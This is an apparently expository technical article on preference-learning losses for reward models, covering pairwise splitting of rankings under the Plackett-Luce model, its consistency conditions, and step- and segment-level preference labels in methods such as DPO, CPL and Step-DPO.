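OpenAI's labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each InstructGPT prompt, which was a quicker way to collect comparisons than showing them two responses at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom K2=K(K-1)/2$ pairs: 6 when $K$ is 4, and 36 when $K$ is 9. If $y_{(1)}$ is the top response and $y_{(K)}$ the bottom one, the loss for one prompt is

$$-\frac{1}{\binom K2}\sum_{j<k}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_{(j)})-r_\phi(x,y_{(k)})\big).$$

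When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* attributes this to the strong correlation between pairs from one ranking, and notes that each of the $K$ responses in a ranking could be used in $K-1$ separate updates. Training on all the pairs from a prompt as one example stopped the overfitting. It also saved computation, since the model processed each response only once.

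Dividing by $\binom K2$ has a separate purpose, which is to keep prompts with more responses from contributing more to the total loss (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

This is a composite likelihood with a weight of $1/\binom K2$ on each component. If the number of responses doesn't depend on how labellers rank them, the weight changes how much each prompt counts but not the reward that the estimate converges to. The overfitting doesn't contradict this, because consistency only describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. OpenAI had 33,000 prompts, and 36 pairs from one ranking contain much less information than 36 separate judgements.

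### The Plackett–Luce model

Checking whether the pairs lead to the right rewards requires a model of the whole ranking. The usual choice is the Plackett–Luce model, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, which builds a ranking by successive choices. Give response $i$ the strength $s_i=e^{r_i}$. The labeller first picks a favourite, choosing each response with a probability proportional to its strength. They set it aside, pick a favourite from the rest in the same way, and continue until nothing is left. The probability of a complete ranking is

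$$P\big(y_{(1)}\succ\dots\succ y_{(K)}\big)=\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{s_{(j)}}{s_{(j)}+s_{(j+1)}+\dots+s_{(K)}}.$$

Three responses, X, Y and Z, have strengths 4, 2 and 1. X comes first with probability 4/7, and Y then beats Z with probability 2/3, so the ranking X, Y, Z has probability 8/21, or 40/105. The probabilities of the other five rankings follow in the same way.

| Ranking | Probability (out of 105) |
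|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 40 |
| X, Z, Y | 20 |
| Y, X, Z | 24 |
| Y, Z, X | 6 |
| Z, X, Y | 10 |
| Z, Y, X | 5 |

X ranks above Y in the first, second and fifth rows, whose probabilities add up to 70/105, or 2/3. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same probability for X and Y alone, since $4/(4+2)=2/3$. The two agree because, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) points out, the order of any subset of items in a Plackett–Luce ranking also follows a Plackett–Luce model with the same strengths. For two items, that is the Bradley–Terry model.

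The property depends on Luce's choice axiom, which says that other options do not affect how a person chooses between two. Labellers may not always behave this way. For example, a labeller who sees the correct population of Canberra in a third response could notice an error in one of the other two and judge those two differently.

### Why the dependence does no harm

Each pair has the correct Bradley–Terry probability, so the general argument for composite likelihoods applies: at the true rewards every pair's score averages zero, and so does their sum. The three responses show the cancellation at work. Differentiating the all-pairs log likelihood with respect to X's reward gives the number of responses that X beat, minus the number it should beat on average, which is $2/3+4/5$, or about 1.47. X beats both of the others in 60 of every 105 rankings, one of them in 34 and neither in 11. The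 derivative is therefore 0.53, −0.47 or −1.47, and its average is

$$\frac{60(0.533)-34(0.467)-11(1.467)}{105}=0.$$

The three verdicts are dependent, but the calculation uses only how often X wins each comparison. *Weighted composite likelihood for linear mixed models in complex samples* (2023) applies the same argument beyond rankings, to pairs of observations in survey data.

The product of pair probabilities describes entire rankings poorly. It treats the three verdicts as independent, so they could form a cycle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. For these strengths, the product gives the two possible cycles a combined probability of 8/45, or about 18%, although a ranking can never contain a cycle. Cattelan (2012) reviews models that represent dependence between comparisons explicitly in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, and finds them more realistic but numerically harder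 to use. An analyst who wants only the rewards does not need these models.

Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, prove a version of this result for the all-pairs split. If the comparisons connect all the items, the independent-pairs model is closest in KL divergence to the true Plackett–Luce distribution when its rewards equal the true ones. The pseudo-true value is then the true value, even though the model wrongly treats the pairs as independent. They also show that the fitted rewards must make each item's average rank under the model match its average rank in the data. For X that average is 1.53, which is 1 plus the probability that Y beats X plus the probability that Z beats X.

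The all-pairs split also assumes less than the full Plackett–Luce model. Any ranking process with the same pair probabilities would lead to the same estimate in the limit, because the expected score depends only on those probabilities. This may be a better reason for InstructGPT's choice than speed, since the full Plackett–Luce likelihood would need the same $K$ rewards per prompt, and the extra arithmetic is trivial compared with running the network.

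### A unique solution

A mean-zero score shows that the true rewards solve the estimating equation, but other rewards may solve it too. Zhao and Xia prove that their split estimators are consistent and have approximately normal errors in large samples if and only if the true parameter is the only point where the expected score is zero.

When every item has its own score, whether the maximum is unique depends on which items the data connect. Two items are linked if a comparison between them has positive weight. Zhao and Xia show that the Plackett–Luce composite likelihood is strictly concave on the log scale, and so has at most one maximum, exactly when a chain of links joins every item to every other. One score has to be fixed, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the likelihood. For the maximum to be finite, there must also be a chain of wins from each item to every other.

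If labellers compare only A with B and C with D, as in the Australian example, the first condition fails. A single ranking of four responses meets the first condition but not the second, because the top response never loses. The likelihood then keeps rising as that response's score grows, so there is no finite estimate. Many rankings of the same responses would fix this, because in a Plackett–Luce model every response sometimes loses.

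Reward-model data rarely include many rankings of the same responses, so the reward model's shared weights have to connect comparisons of different responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that when the reward is a linear function of known features, estimates from the InstructGPT-style split converge to the true reward, although with less precision than those from the full Plackett–Luce likelihood. A deep network is harder to analyse because many settings of its weights can produce identical rewards. At most, the data can determine the differences between rewards for the same prompt.

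The theory also allows the items to be parts of responses. Labellers could rank $K$ candidate next steps after one prefix, and a developer could split that ranking into pairs in the same way. The developer would still need a way to link rankings made after different prefixes.

### Which pairs an analyst can leave out

With many items, even counting all the pairs takes time, so researchers looked for smaller sets of pairs that would still give the right answer. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) split rankings into pairs and chose parameters to match certain averages in the data. They identified consistent and inconsistent ways of splitting. Zhao and Xia extended this work to composite likelihood.

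Their framework has two sets of weights. Position weights determine how much each pair of places in the ranking counts, such as first against third. Item weights determine how much each pair of items counts, whatever their places. For the Plackett–Luce model, Zhao and Xia prove that the estimate is consistent if and only if both sets satisfy a condition:

- The position weights are a weighted union of patterns of the form "position $k$ against everything below it". First place therefore has one weight for its comparisons with all lower places, second place has another weight for everything below it, and so on. Some of these weights can be zero.
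- The item weights are connected and symmetric. Connected means that a chain of positively weighted pairs joins all the items. Symmetric means that X beating Y counts as much as Y beating X.

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, showed that the position condition is sufficient when all item weights are equal. Zhao and Xia later proved that it is also necessary and worked out the condition on item weights.

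To see why the position condition works, suppose a developer keeps only the winner's comparisons. The data then contain "X beats Y" whenever X comes first, and "Y beats X" whenever Y comes first. The labeller chooses the winner with probability proportional to strength, so the odds between these two events are $s_X/s_Y$, which are the correct odds for X against Y. The same is true of second place, because the labeller chooses among the remaining responses in the same way, so the odds between any two of them are also correct.

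Symmetry matters because weighting one response's wins more than the other's biases the fitted odds. If X and Y were the only two responses and each win for X counted double, the fitted odds of X beating Y would be 4 instead of 2. The same bias affects any loss whose weights depend on which response won.

Other selections can look just as sensible but converge to the wrong odds. The next table gives the odds that each split converges to for X, Y and Z, calculated from the six ranking probabilities above.

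| Pairs kept | X against Y | X against Z | Y against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| First place against each of the others | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Last place against each of the others | 2.73 | 5.82 | 2.13 |
| First against last | 3.33 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Neighbouring places only | 1.66 | 2.92 | 1.76 |

The model treats a ranking as a series of proportional choices of the best remaining response, but reading the ranking from the bottom up does not give a series of proportional choices of the worst. A developer can therefore expect to recover the right gaps by comparing one chosen response with several rejected ones, but not by comparing one rejected response with several better ones.

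Keeping only pairs of neighbours in the ranking makes the estimated gaps between responses too small. A strong response X and a weak response Z tend to end up far apart, so when they are neighbours, Z is more likely than usual to have done well.

These results depend on the noise in the labeller's judgements. In a random utility model, each response has a mean utility plus random noise, and the labeller ranks the responses by the totals. Gumbel noise, which is skewed, gives the Plackett–Luce model, while normal noise gives a ranking version of Thurstone's model. Zhao and Xia prove that for a class of symmetric noise distributions, including the normal, the estimate is consistent if and only if all pairs of positions have equal weight and the item weights are connected and symmetric. Comparing only the winner with each of the other responses gives a consistent estimate under Gumbel noise but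 not under normal noise.

That makes the all-pairs split the safest choice for a developer who doesn't know how labellers form their rankings. InstructGPT's loss meets both theorems' requirements on the weights, but it uses a logistic formula for each pair, which would be slightly wrong if the noise were normally distributed.

### Precision and running time

Zhao and Xia also compared methods on simulated rankings of 10 items. They drew the true scores at random between 0 and 5, generated rankings from the model and averaged the results over 50,000 trials. They measured precision by the mean squared error multiplied by the number of rankings, which approaches a constant as the number of rankings grows.

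For the Plackett–Luce model, Zhao and Xia compared two methods that split rankings into pairs with one that uses whole rankings. Khetan and Oh's method uses a consistent split with equal item weights. Zhao and Xia's own method starts from that estimate and refits the model, giving each pair of items the weight $1/(|\text{gap}|+4)$, where the gap is the difference between their first-round scores. Closely matched pairs therefore count for more, and the weights remain symmetric. Maystre and Grossglauser's 2015 method uses whole rankings and iterates toward the full maximum likelihood estimate. Zhao and Xia ran it for two iterations.

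| Method | Precision on large datasets | Speed on large datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Maystre and Grossglauser, two steps | best | slowest |
| Zhao and Xia, weighted pairs | second | second |
| Khetan and Oh, equal item weights | third | fastest |

Precision and speed trade off exactly. With normal noise, however, the all-pairs composite likelihood was both more precise and faster than an earlier moment-matching method. Splitting rankings into pairs has a clearer advantage in that case because the full likelihood has no closed formula.

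The simulations used data from the same models that the methods assumed, so they measure precision when the assumptions hold but give little evidence about what happens when labellers behave differently. They also used ten items with many rankings each, which is very different from reward-model data. Reweighting pairs can improve precision without biasing the result, as long as the weights don't depend on which item won, and this finding seems the most likely to apply to reward-model data.

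### Keeping only the best and the worst

The crucial case in Zhao and Xia's proof that no other position weights work is the comparison between first and last place. They first show that a consistent rule must stay consistent on any run of neighbouring positions, because very strong and very weak items could fill all the places above and below. They then work up from short rankings to longer ones, which leaves only one possible exception, a rule that puts the wrong weight on the comparison between first and last place. Subtracting the part known to work leaves a rule that uses only those two places, so it is enough to prove that this rule fails.

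The ranking probabilities show the failure when X, Y and Z have strengths 4, 2 and 1. X comes first and Z last in 40 of every 105 rankings, and the reverse happens in 5, so the odds are 8 instead of the true 4. For X and Y, the counts are 20 and 6, giving odds of 3.33 instead of 2. For Y and Z, they are 24 and 10, giving 2.4 instead of 2.

These three numbers fit together perfectly, since $3.33\times2.4=8$. A Bradley–Terry model therefore fits the selected pairs exactly, and nothing about the fit would warn a developer that the gaps were wrong. For three items there is a simple formula. If $S$ is the sum of the strengths, then

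$$\frac{P(i\text{ first},\,j\text{ last})}{P(j\text{ first},\,i\text{ last})}=\frac{s_i/(S-s_i)}{s_j/(S-s_j)}.$$

The right-hand side is the odds that $i$ comes first divided by the odds that $j$ does. Each item's fitted score therefore converges, up to a shared constant, to its log odds of being ranked first, not to the log of its strength. The odds of coming first are 4/3 for X, 2/5 for Y and 1/6 for Z.

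A stronger item always has better odds of coming first, so the estimate keeps the order X, Y, Z and would pick the right response out of the three. But the estimate is not consistent. The gap between X and Y grows from 0.69 to 1.20, while the gap between Y and Z grows only from 0.69 to 0.88. Because the gaps grow by different factors, a developer who trained a policy on these rewards could not undo the error by adjusting $\beta$.

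The distortion grows with the length of the list. Zhao and Xia's counterexample has one item of strength 2 and $K-1$ items of strength 1. The strong item comes first with probability $2/(K+1)$ and last with probability $2/(K(K+1))$. Dividing the first probability by the second gives fitted odds of $K$ for the strong item against any other item, although the true odds are always 2.

Rankings of different lengths can also put the fitted rewards in the wrong order. Suppose labellers repeatedly rank a response of strength 2.5 together with two ordinary responses of strength 1, and separately rank a response of strength 2 together with eight ordinary responses of strength 1, all for the same prompt. If a developer keeps only the best and worst from each ranking, the fitted odds of beating an ordinary response are 4.375 for the first and 9 for the second, so the weaker response gets the higher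 reward. The selection alone causes this reversal, since every label is a verdict that a labeller gave and each pair that appears has the right majority winner.

In the TGDPO experiments, a reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to form each training pair. A fixed reward model ranks the same responses identically every time, so its labels for a given pair never conflict, and the data alone put no upper limit on the reward gap. If its rankings instead followed the Plackett–Luce model, a response twice as strong as each of its four equal rivals would get fitted odds of 5 instead of 2. That calculation applies more directly when people do the ranking. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so their rankings contain noise, and keeping all the pairs avoids turning that noise into larger reward gaps.

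## What a judgement on a step or segment measures

A labeller who compares complete responses can see everything that the reward depends on. A judgement on one step or segment is harder to interpret, because a step's value depends partly on what it makes possible later. A composite likelihood requires the right probability for each component, so a developer who trains on such judgements has to know what the labeller compared.

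### What whole-response labels leave open

Labels on whole responses constrain only the total value, so they can't be used to infer the value of each part. For example, if a two-step solution earns 1 point, the first step could be worth 0 and the second 1, or the reverse, and no number of whole-response comparisons can show which.

The same freedom exists for longer responses. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus everything written before part $t$, and choose any function $\Phi$ of such prefixes. Now change the reward of every part to

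$$r'(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

When we add up the rewards, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel, so the total changes only by $\Phi$ at the end of the response minus $\Phi$ at the prompt. If $\Phi$ has the same value at the end of every response, all the totals for a prompt shift by the same amount and the comparison probabilities don't change.

This change is called potential-based reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other change, except multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make the learned policy worse unless more is known about the task. The statement about comparisons follows directly from the cancellation rather than from their theorem, which concerns policies.

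Conversely, for text, any two sets of part rewards that give every response the same total are related by shaping. Each prefix can be reached in only one way, so the differences between the two sets, added up from the prompt to that prefix, define a potential.

The Australian example shows how much this leaves undetermined. The shifted rewards below use a potential of −2 after "The capital is Canberra.", 1 after "The capital is Sydney." and 0 everywhere else.

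| Response | True rewards of the two sentences | Shifted rewards | Total under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Canberra, half a million) | 2, 1 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| B (Canberra, five million) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| C (Sydney, five million) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| D (Sydney, half a million) | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0 |

The shifted rewards are one point higher for the sentence about Sydney than for the one about Canberra, but they predict the same whole-response labels. The ordering of parts that share a prefix also stays the same, because it depends on the totals that each part leads to. The labels cannot determine the reward for each sentence by itself.

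*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. This holds for picking the best of several responses, but not for comparing the rewards of individual sentences.

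### The token scores that DPO learns

DPO settles on one of the many possible sets of token rewards. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out which one by treating text generation as a series of decisions, with the prefix as the current state and the next token as the action. The value of a prefix, $V(s)$, measures how much future reward the best policy can get from there, after paying the KL price for moving away from the reference model. It is zero at the end of a response, and before that it satisfies

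$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V(s'))/\beta},$$

where $s'$ is the prefix after adding token $a$. At the prompt, $V$ equals the $\beta\log Z(x)$ of the original DPO derivation. The best policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s).$$

The left side is DPO's score for a token. The right side is the token's advantage, which is the value of choosing that token minus the value of the prefix. The advantage is also a shaped reward with $V$ as the potential, so the scores in a response add up to its true total reward minus $V$ at the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward that fits a Bradley–Terry model of whole responses can be written this way, if the responses start from the same prompt and run to the end.

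All the tokens that could follow a prefix share the same $V(s)$, so their scores rank them by the reward they lead to. Across prefixes, $V(s)$ varies and the scores are no longer comparable. To see this in the Australian example, set $\beta=1$ and suppose the reference model names each city half the time. It gives the right population 90% of the time after Canberra but only 10% of the time after Sydney. At the optimum, the token scores add up to these sentence scores:

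| Response | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.63 | −0.93 | −0.30 |
| C | −2.14 | 0.84 | −1.30 |
| D | −2.14 | −0.16 | −2.30 |

The sums are 1 point apart, as they should be. The second sentences of A and C each earn 1 point for a correct figure, but C's sentence scores far higher because the reference model rarely gets Sydney's population right. A's sentence has the lower score even though it leads to the higher total. Adding up the scores from the prompt onward makes them comparable again, because that sum equals the reward so far plus the value of the current prefix, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

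These results describe the optimum with unlimited data, and there is only limited evidence that trained models get close to it. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation, changed the offer from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and turned an entry-level job into a management position. The token scores identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is a hand-picked example, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

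*AlignDistil* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO's token scores as rewards for further training. It notes that DPO rewards are usually less accurate than those from a separate reward model. To close this gap, it contrasts a DPO model with one trained on reversed preferences.

### Labels on short segments of behaviour

Asking people to judge parts of a response could supply information that whole-response labels lack. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected judgements of short segments from simulated robot tasks and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. The reward model summed its predicted rewards over each clip and applied one logistic function to the difference between the sums. With 700 labels per task, the robots did nearly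 as well as robots trained on the true reward.

Every clip comparison has its own label, so the sum of these losses is a composite likelihood. Dependence between clips from one game, or between steps of one written response, makes the estimates less precise but not inconsistent, as it does for pairs from one ranking. The main concern is whether people compare the reward collected within each clip, as the model assumes.

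Labellers seem to have given credit for what a clip was likely to lead to as well as for what happened in it. The clips generally began in different situations, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge makes the comparisons harder to interpret. In Enduro, a racing game, labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. The resulting policy beat one trained by a standard algorithm on the game's own score.

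Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, and a person judging a single reasoning step may have the same difficulty.

### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested two accounts of what people compare. Suppose segment $\xi$ runs from state $s$ to state $s'$ and collects reward $R(\xi)$ on the way. In the partial-return model, which Christiano and colleagues used, only the collected reward matters:

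$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\sigma\big(R(\xi_1)-R(\xi_2)\big).$$

In the regret model, people compare how far each segment fell short of the best available choices. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most future reward obtainable from $s$, without any KL price. When actions have predictable results, as when a token is added to a text,

$$\mathrm{regret}(\xi)=V^*(s)-\big[R(\xi)+V^*(s')\big],\qquad P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\xi_2)-\mathrm{regret}(\xi_1)\big).$$

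Suppose a player loses 1 point per move until reaching a goal four moves away. One segment takes two moves towards the goal, and another takes two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first segment ends two moves from the goal, so its regret is $-4-(-2-2)=0$. The second ends six moves away, so its regret is $-4-(-2-6)=4$. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

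The partial-return model can also favour the worse choice. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because the clip stops before it hits the wall. Mathematical reasoning has a similar problem if the only reward comes from the final answer. Every earlier step then has a partial return of zero, so the model predicts that a good step and a useless one are equally likely to be preferred.

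The models agree when comparing two complete responses to the same prompt, because both responses have the same starting value and a final value of zero, which leaves only the difference in total reward. The standard method for fine-tuning language models can therefore be derived from either model, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes. Developers have to choose between the models only when they split responses into parts.

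### What people compared in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. Drivers gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each move, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants saw the points as dollar amounts. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

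They measured each model's loss on preferences it had not been fitted to, where a lower loss means better prediction. They also fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the segment's starting value, collected reward and final value.

| Model | Weight on $V^*(s)$ | Weight on $R(\xi)$ | Weight on $V^*(s')$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
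| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

The partial return model achieves half of the flexible model's improvement over guessing, and the regret model achieves 83%. People gave the final position almost as much weight as the collected reward, but gave the starting position only about half the weight that the regret model requires, so they partly credited a segment for starting in a good place.

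The study is unusually strong in that the researchers knew the true reward and could calculate every value exactly. But it excluded nearly two-thirds of its participants and used a simple game whose rules the participants had just learned. People who judge steps in a proof or a legal argument may find it much harder to estimate what the best continuation would achieve. Knox and colleagues also suspect that training and interface design affect what people compare, so a developer might influence what people compare through the instructions.

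Learning with the regret model also produced better rewards. On 100 randomly generated delivery maps, with artificial labels that followed each model exactly, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often at every dataset size. With human labels, both models did well on large datasets, but the regret model succeeded more often on small ones.

One weakness of partial return came from the choice of segments. If both segments in every pair have the same number of moves, adding a constant to the reward for each move leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward of +1 per move would fit the labels as well as −1, but the best policy would then be to avoid the goal forever. In the first batch of data, both segments always had the same number of moves before the game ended, and the partial-return policies did worse than moving at random. Knox and colleagues then added pairs whose segments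 ended at different times. The averaged segment rewards of Yin and colleagues leave the same constant undetermined.

### From segment judgements back to whole responses

If a developer fits segment rewards with the partial-return model when the judges compared segments by regret, each segment's fitted reward is minus its regret. Summing these rewards over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the true total reward minus $V^*$ at the prompt, so the sums rank whole responses to the same prompt correctly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this misreading in detail. Rafailov and colleagues observe that treating the advantage as a reward also preserves the optimal policy.

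The weights from the delivery game do not cancel. If judges weigh segments that way, the fitted rewards for the parts of a response add up to

$$\text{true total}+0.41\sum_{\text{intermediate }s}V^*(s)-0.53\,V^*(x),$$

where 0.41 is the difference between 0.94 and 0.53. The sum therefore favours responses that pass through promising positions, even if they waste them.

Suppose one response opens with a step from which 10 points are possible, then makes a mistake and earns nothing. Another opens with a step from which 2 points are possible and earns both. Without the shared constant, the fitted totals are 4.1 for the first and 2.8 for the second, so the worse response gets the higher total. These totals follow from the published weights by simple algebra. No study appears to have estimated such weights for people who judge text.

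Comparing only parts that follow the same prefix avoids most of this problem, because the starting value is then the same on both sides and cancels, whatever weight people give it. The comparison then depends on the collected reward plus 0.94 times the final value, which is very close to the total that the part can lead to. Same-prefix labels are therefore less sensitive to how people judge, but they don't determine the constant for each prefix, which has to be set another way before scores from different prefixes can be added.

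### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, fix these constants by training a policy instead of a reward model. Their method, CPL, assumes that people follow the regret model. It uses a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness in the policy, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the bonus. The advantage under the best policy is then $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. Without discounting of later actions, substituting this into the regret model gives the loss

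$$-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{\xi^+}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha\sum_{\xi^-}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big),$$

where $\xi^+$ is the preferred segment and $\xi^-$ the other one. The loss resembles DPO without a reference model, but the segments can start in different places and stop before the end. Each comparison gets one logistic function, applied to the summed scores of a segment.

The probabilities of all possible next actions must add up to 1, so the model cannot add an arbitrary constant to every score after a prefix. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, CPL recovers the optimal policy. They also prove that the learned scores are the correct advantages for some reward, whatever the data. Many policies may still fit a limited dataset equally well, including some that favour actions that never appear in the data.

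In simulated robot-arm tasks, CPL matched earlier reinforcement-learning methods while training 1.6 times as fast, and with denser preference data it beat them on five of six tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still builds on CPL's regret model. But CPL's consistency proof depends on that model. If people subtract only half of the starting value, as in the delivery game, CPL's probabilities are wrong when the segments being compared have different starting values.

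### Step labels in mathematical reasoning

Developers can easily produce several continuations of one prefix with a language model. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, used this to compare single reasoning steps. They had a model solve mathematics problems step by step and kept the solutions with wrong final answers. A person or GPT-4 then found the first incorrect step in each solution, which became the losing step. The model wrote new continuations from the correct steps before it. If a continuation reached the right answer and a further check found its first step correct, that step became the winning step.

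In one problem, the goal is to find the smallest positive $x$ such that $x+4609$ leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. Both solutions correctly reach −2505. The losing step adds $12\cdot210$ and gets 30 instead of 15, while the winning step divides by 12 and finds the correct remainder, 3. The loss applies DPO to this one pair of steps, given the problem and the earlier steps.

About 10,000 such pairs raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on the MATH benchmark from 61.7% to 64.7%. A 7-billion-parameter version improved from 54.8% to 55.8%.

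The winning step has to lead to the right answer, so the label partly measures later success. Leave out the correctness checks for a moment, and suppose that step $i$ leads the model to the right answer with probability $p_i$. Draw two continuations from the same prefix and keep the pair only if exactly one succeeds. The probability that step $i$ beats step $j$ is then

$$\frac{p_i(1-p_j)}{p_i(1-p_j)+p_j(1-p_i)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\right).$$

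This is exactly a Bradley–Terry model, with the log odds of later success as the reward. If one step leads to success 80% of the time and another 50%, the first wins 80% of the kept pairs. This is a special case of Pukdee and colleagues' theorem about winners and losers drawn independently from two distributions. A per-part loss on such data would correctly rank the next steps by how often the model goes on to succeed after each one.

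With correctness checks, if the judge is consistent, a step marked incorrect can only lose and a step marked correct can only win. Because the labels never conflict, they give no information about how much better one correct step is than another. The same is true of labels from a fixed reward model.

### Success under which policy?

Many step labels measure whether the current model succeeds when it finishes the solution from that step. In the data for *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a process reward model, which scores individual steps, marks a step as correct if it is consistent with a correct final answer across at least eight sampled completions. Because such a label evaluates everything written so far, a good step may be marked incorrect if it follows a fatal error, and a pointless step may be marked correct if the proof is nearly finished. These labels are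 therefore most informative when the steps being compared share a prefix.

These labels also depend on the ability of the model that writes the completions. A step that starts an elegant approach may get a lower label than a clumsy step if the model can finish only from the clumsy one. The labels correctly order steps that share a prefix for this model's current behaviour, but possibly not for the better policy that training is meant to produce.

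*GPO* (2025) analyses step comparisons of this kind. It proves that when the preferences follow a step's advantage under the reference model, the best policy for step-level DPO also solves a weighted form of reinforcement learning. Each step's weight is $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is that advantage. In experiments, the GPO version of DPO outperformed ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by about 1 to 7 points. The theorem concerns a simplified variant, so these results do not test it directly.

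The policy in this theorem does not quite recover the whole-response ordering. Each step's fitted score is its advantage under the reference model minus a correction, $c(s)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{A/\beta}]$, that depends on the prefix. Over a whole response, the advantages add up to the true total minus a constant for the prompt, but the sum of the corrections can differ between responses to the same prompt. The corrections tend to be larger at prefixes where a few unlikely next steps are much better than the rest.

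In the Australian example, with the same reference probabilities as before and $\beta=0.1$, the gap between B and C grows from 1 to 1.58. If the reference model were instead right 10% of the time after Canberra and 90% after Sydney, the gap would shrink to 0.42. This reduction of 0.58 would reverse the sign of any smaller true gap. With $\beta=1$ the gap changes by only about 0.02, so the effect matters mainly when the penalty for leaving the reference model is weak.

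Step labels from other sources measure different things. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), some methods use tree search to estimate the value of each step, and others use a stronger model to judge whether the step is correct. CausalFlow changes a step to find out whether it caused the failure, then pairs the faulty step with a corrected one. A developer who mixes these labels in one loss assumes they all measure the same reward, but a step can easily be correct without being useful.

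*Full-Step-DPO* (2025) notes that Step-DPO trains only on the first incorrect step, and instead trains on every step using rewards from a process reward model. This uses more of each solution, but it also includes steps that follow different prefixes. When a step comes after an early error, a judge must decide whether to give it credit for being valid given the mistake, or no credit because the answer will be wrong anyway. Step-DPO avoids this decision by stopping at the first error.

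### Separate verdicts on reasoning and answers

A safety label for a whole response may not be correct for each part of it. Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, studied models that write out their reasoning before a final answer. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, 25.2% of one model's responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer, and 1.3% combined safe reasoning with an unsafe answer. A label based only on the final answer would be wrong for the reasoning in about a quarter of these responses.

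Separate labels are less reliable for some parts of a response than for others. Five people judged the reasoning and answers from 100 prompts, with substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Against their judgements, six automatic safety evaluators were all 5 to 24 percentage points less accurate on reasoning than on answers. GPT-4o was the most accurate on reasoning, at 85%. Errors that depend on a segment's content could bias the fitted reward, and more labels from the same evaluator would not remove that bias.

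In training, Yun and colleagues have a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, score the reasoning and the answer separately for five responses to each prompt. Two loss terms fit the policy's scores for each segment to these judgements. Leaving aside the adjustment for length, the prefix constants cancel for the five reasoning segments, because they all follow the same prompt, but not for the five answers, which follow different reasoning. GPT-4o-mini rates how safe an answer is, while the policy's score measures how much more likely the answer has become after that particular reasoning.

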